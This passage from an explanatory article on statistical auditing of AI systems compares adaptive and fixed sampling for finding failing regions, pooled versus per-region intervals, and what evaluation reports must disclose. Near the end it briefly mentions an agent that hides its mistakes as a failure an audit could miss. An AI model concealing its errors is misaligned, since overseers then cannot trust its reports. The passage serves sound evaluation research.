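The adaptive auditor used small neural networks to predict accuracy from the text of each question, and retrained them after every result. It then chose from the 5% of questions with the lowest predicted accuracy, or explored more widely if that group seemed to meet the requirement. One fixed strategy sampled evenly across known groups, and another used 30 extra questions to learn where to sample but did not update after that. Zhou and colleagues simulated each audit 100 times, with up to 250 questions each time.

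The adaptive auditor detected the flaws much more often than the fixed strategies. Flawed versions frequently passed audits that used the fixed strategies. These passes were mathematically correct under the definition of a pass, since the strategies would not have settled on the failing region, but a reader who saw only the word "passed" could easily conclude that the model was robust.

An auditor who knew the failing region in advance could detect it within about 15 to 25 questions. No method reported a failing region in the version without a flaw. Most audits of that version ended in a pass, but the adaptive auditor needed substantially more questions because it kept moving to the areas that seemed weakest.

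The flawed region, chemistry, was large. It accounts for 187 of the 448 questions (42%), so random sampling would reach it in nearly half of runs. The fixed strategies did poorly even on this region, which suggests they would do worse on one close to the 5% minimum, but the adaptive auditor would also have more trouble finding a region that small.

### The clinical-notes experiment

The other main experiment used a real system, a language-model program that a hospital project had built to extract information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Zhou and colleagues had human labels for 81 notes in 28 categories, for a total of 2,268 comparisons.

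The program's labels matched the human labels 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% in one category to 100% in another. With a required rate of 83%, an audit of the overall average would have found no problem, even though 11 of the 28 categories fell short.

The researchers simulated each audit 40 times with up to 400 comparisons. The adaptive auditor didn't know any category's accuracy and chose comparisons using only their text. It learned to sample less accurate categories more often, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor chose it. The differences between methods were similar to those on GPQA. The adaptive auditor was more successful than every other auditor except one whose designers already knew a category where the program did badly.

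Each category makes up 3.6% of the comparisons. The paper requires a failing region to cover at least 5% of them, so a single bad category would not count as one, though a group of two could. An evaluator who cares about every category would have to set a lower minimum, which can make the search harder.

### One average or a claim for every region

The audit combines evidence from all regions into one claim. An evaluator who wants to estimate an average or compare two systems can also pool the evidence, or can analyze each region separately. A pooled analysis treats all the runs as one series of data about a stated mix of regions. A region-by-region analysis keeps a separate interval for each region, and all the intervals are valid simultaneously.

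Hait calculates how many more runs separate intervals require in a simple case. With *J* equally weighted regions, each region gets 1/*J* of the runs, so its interval is about √*J* times as wide as the pooled interval. Averaging the intervals doesn't make the result narrower. Since width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, the evaluator needs about *J* times as many runs to reach the same precision. Each interval also needs a smaller error rate, which raises the total further.

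Hait simulated a comparison between Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B using their recorded answers in 57 school and professional subjects. Each paired run gave both models the same question and prompt. The simulated evaluator stopped once it had established that Llama was better on average. A pooled analysis needed a median of 305 paired runs, whether the average weighted the subjects equally, by number of questions, or with extra weight on science. Combining a separate interval for each subject took about 24,000 to 30,000 paired runs.

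Even these larger tests only had to show which model was better on average, not in each subject. Hait also cautions that combining separate intervals is an unnecessarily conservative way to test an average, and the simulation didn't include the sharper methods that exist. The difference of 80 to 100 times therefore comes from keeping 57 separate intervals and doesn't show a general advantage of pooling.

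Between these extremes, an evaluator can name a few mixes in advance, such as consumer use, office work and coding. When Hait checked the results after every ten paired runs, showing that Llama was better on one mix took a median of 185 to 205 runs. Showing that it was better on all three took 285, and producing separate intervals for all three took 445. The plans that needed 285 and 445 runs used information from the full results, so a real evaluator might need more.

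A pooled claim can hide the failures that a safety evaluator is looking for. If a model fails half the time in one of 57 equally weighted regions, that region adds less than one percentage point to the average failure rate. An evaluator needs evidence about each region to rule out such a failure rate in any of them, but not to estimate the average.

The choice also affects where the runs should go. Neyman allocation suits a single average, but to minimise the combined width of separate intervals, each region's number of runs should be roughly proportional to its Neyman share raised to the power 2/3. In the earlier example with a safe region and a risky one, this would reduce the risky region's share of the runs from 58% to 56%.

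### What each design can support

The same set of results can support one claim and not another, depending on how the evaluator chose the runs.

| How the evaluator chose the runs | What the results can support | What they can't show alone |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling with a fixed number of runs | The average failure rate, and a less precise rate for each region | An unbiased rate for whichever region looked worst |
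| Adaptive sampling with known probabilities, all above zero | The average for a stated mix, after reweighting | A precise rate for regions with few runs |
| Adaptive choice of region, then a random case within it | That a failing region exists, or a valid interval for each region | An unbiased rate from simply counting a region's failures |
| A search, then fresh random runs in the region it found | The failure rate of that region | Whether the search missed a worse one |
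| Cases that a person wrote or picked by hand | That the system can fail in these ways | How often it fails in ordinary use |
| An adaptive audit that ended in a pass | That this strategy did not settle on failing regions | That no failing region exists, unless the strategy would have found one |

One evaluation can combine several designs. For example, the evaluator could estimate the average from an exploration floor, use the remaining runs to search for failures, and reserve 50 fresh runs to measure the worst region the search finds. Pooling the three sets of runs into one failure rate would make that rate hard to interpret.

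### What a report must disclose

A reader who sees "ten failures in 50 runs" can't tell whether the evaluator planned 50 runs, continued because of an early failure, or picked the worst of ten regions. These histories call for different estimates. To check the claim, the reader needs to know:

- the target quantity, the mix of cases, the boundaries of the regions and the required pass rate, with the date when the evaluator fixed each one
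- the rule for choosing the next run, the rule for stopping, and the budget
- every run in order, with its region, its result and, where the estimate uses reweighting, the probability of choosing it
- every region that the evaluator abandoned, and how many runs it got
- how many prompts, attacks or versions of the system the evaluator tried before choosing the one in the report
- which runs belonged to the search and which confirmed its findings

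With this record, anyone can repeat the calculation in the three-region audit and confirm that the evidence reached 25.3. They also need to know that the auditor chose the 70% bet beforehand, because an auditor who tried several bets and reported the most successful one would have more than a 5% chance of a false alarm. The auditor could avoid this by dividing the initial stake among the bets and adding up the results.

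Hait recommends a held-out test or a plan fixed in advance when the evaluator has tuned the regions, outcomes or stopping rule after looking at data. Anytime-valid methods allow adaptive choices during the test, but they don't correct for an unrestricted search before it.

An evaluator who reports a pass also needs evidence that the search was good enough to find flaws. The evaluator could run the same audit on versions of the system with deliberately added flaws, much as the GPQA experiment did, and report how often the audit found them. If it found 18 of 20 flaws that each affected 5% of cases, a pass would be stronger evidence than if it had found only two. The added flaws would have to resemble the failures that matter, since an audit that detects wrong chemistry answers may still miss an agent that hides its mistakes.

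The evaluator can publish the record without publishing dangerous prompts by replacing each prompt with a code number. The calculations require only each prompt's region, selection probability and result. An independent reviewer would need access to the prompts themselves to check the judge's decisions or the boundaries of the regions.
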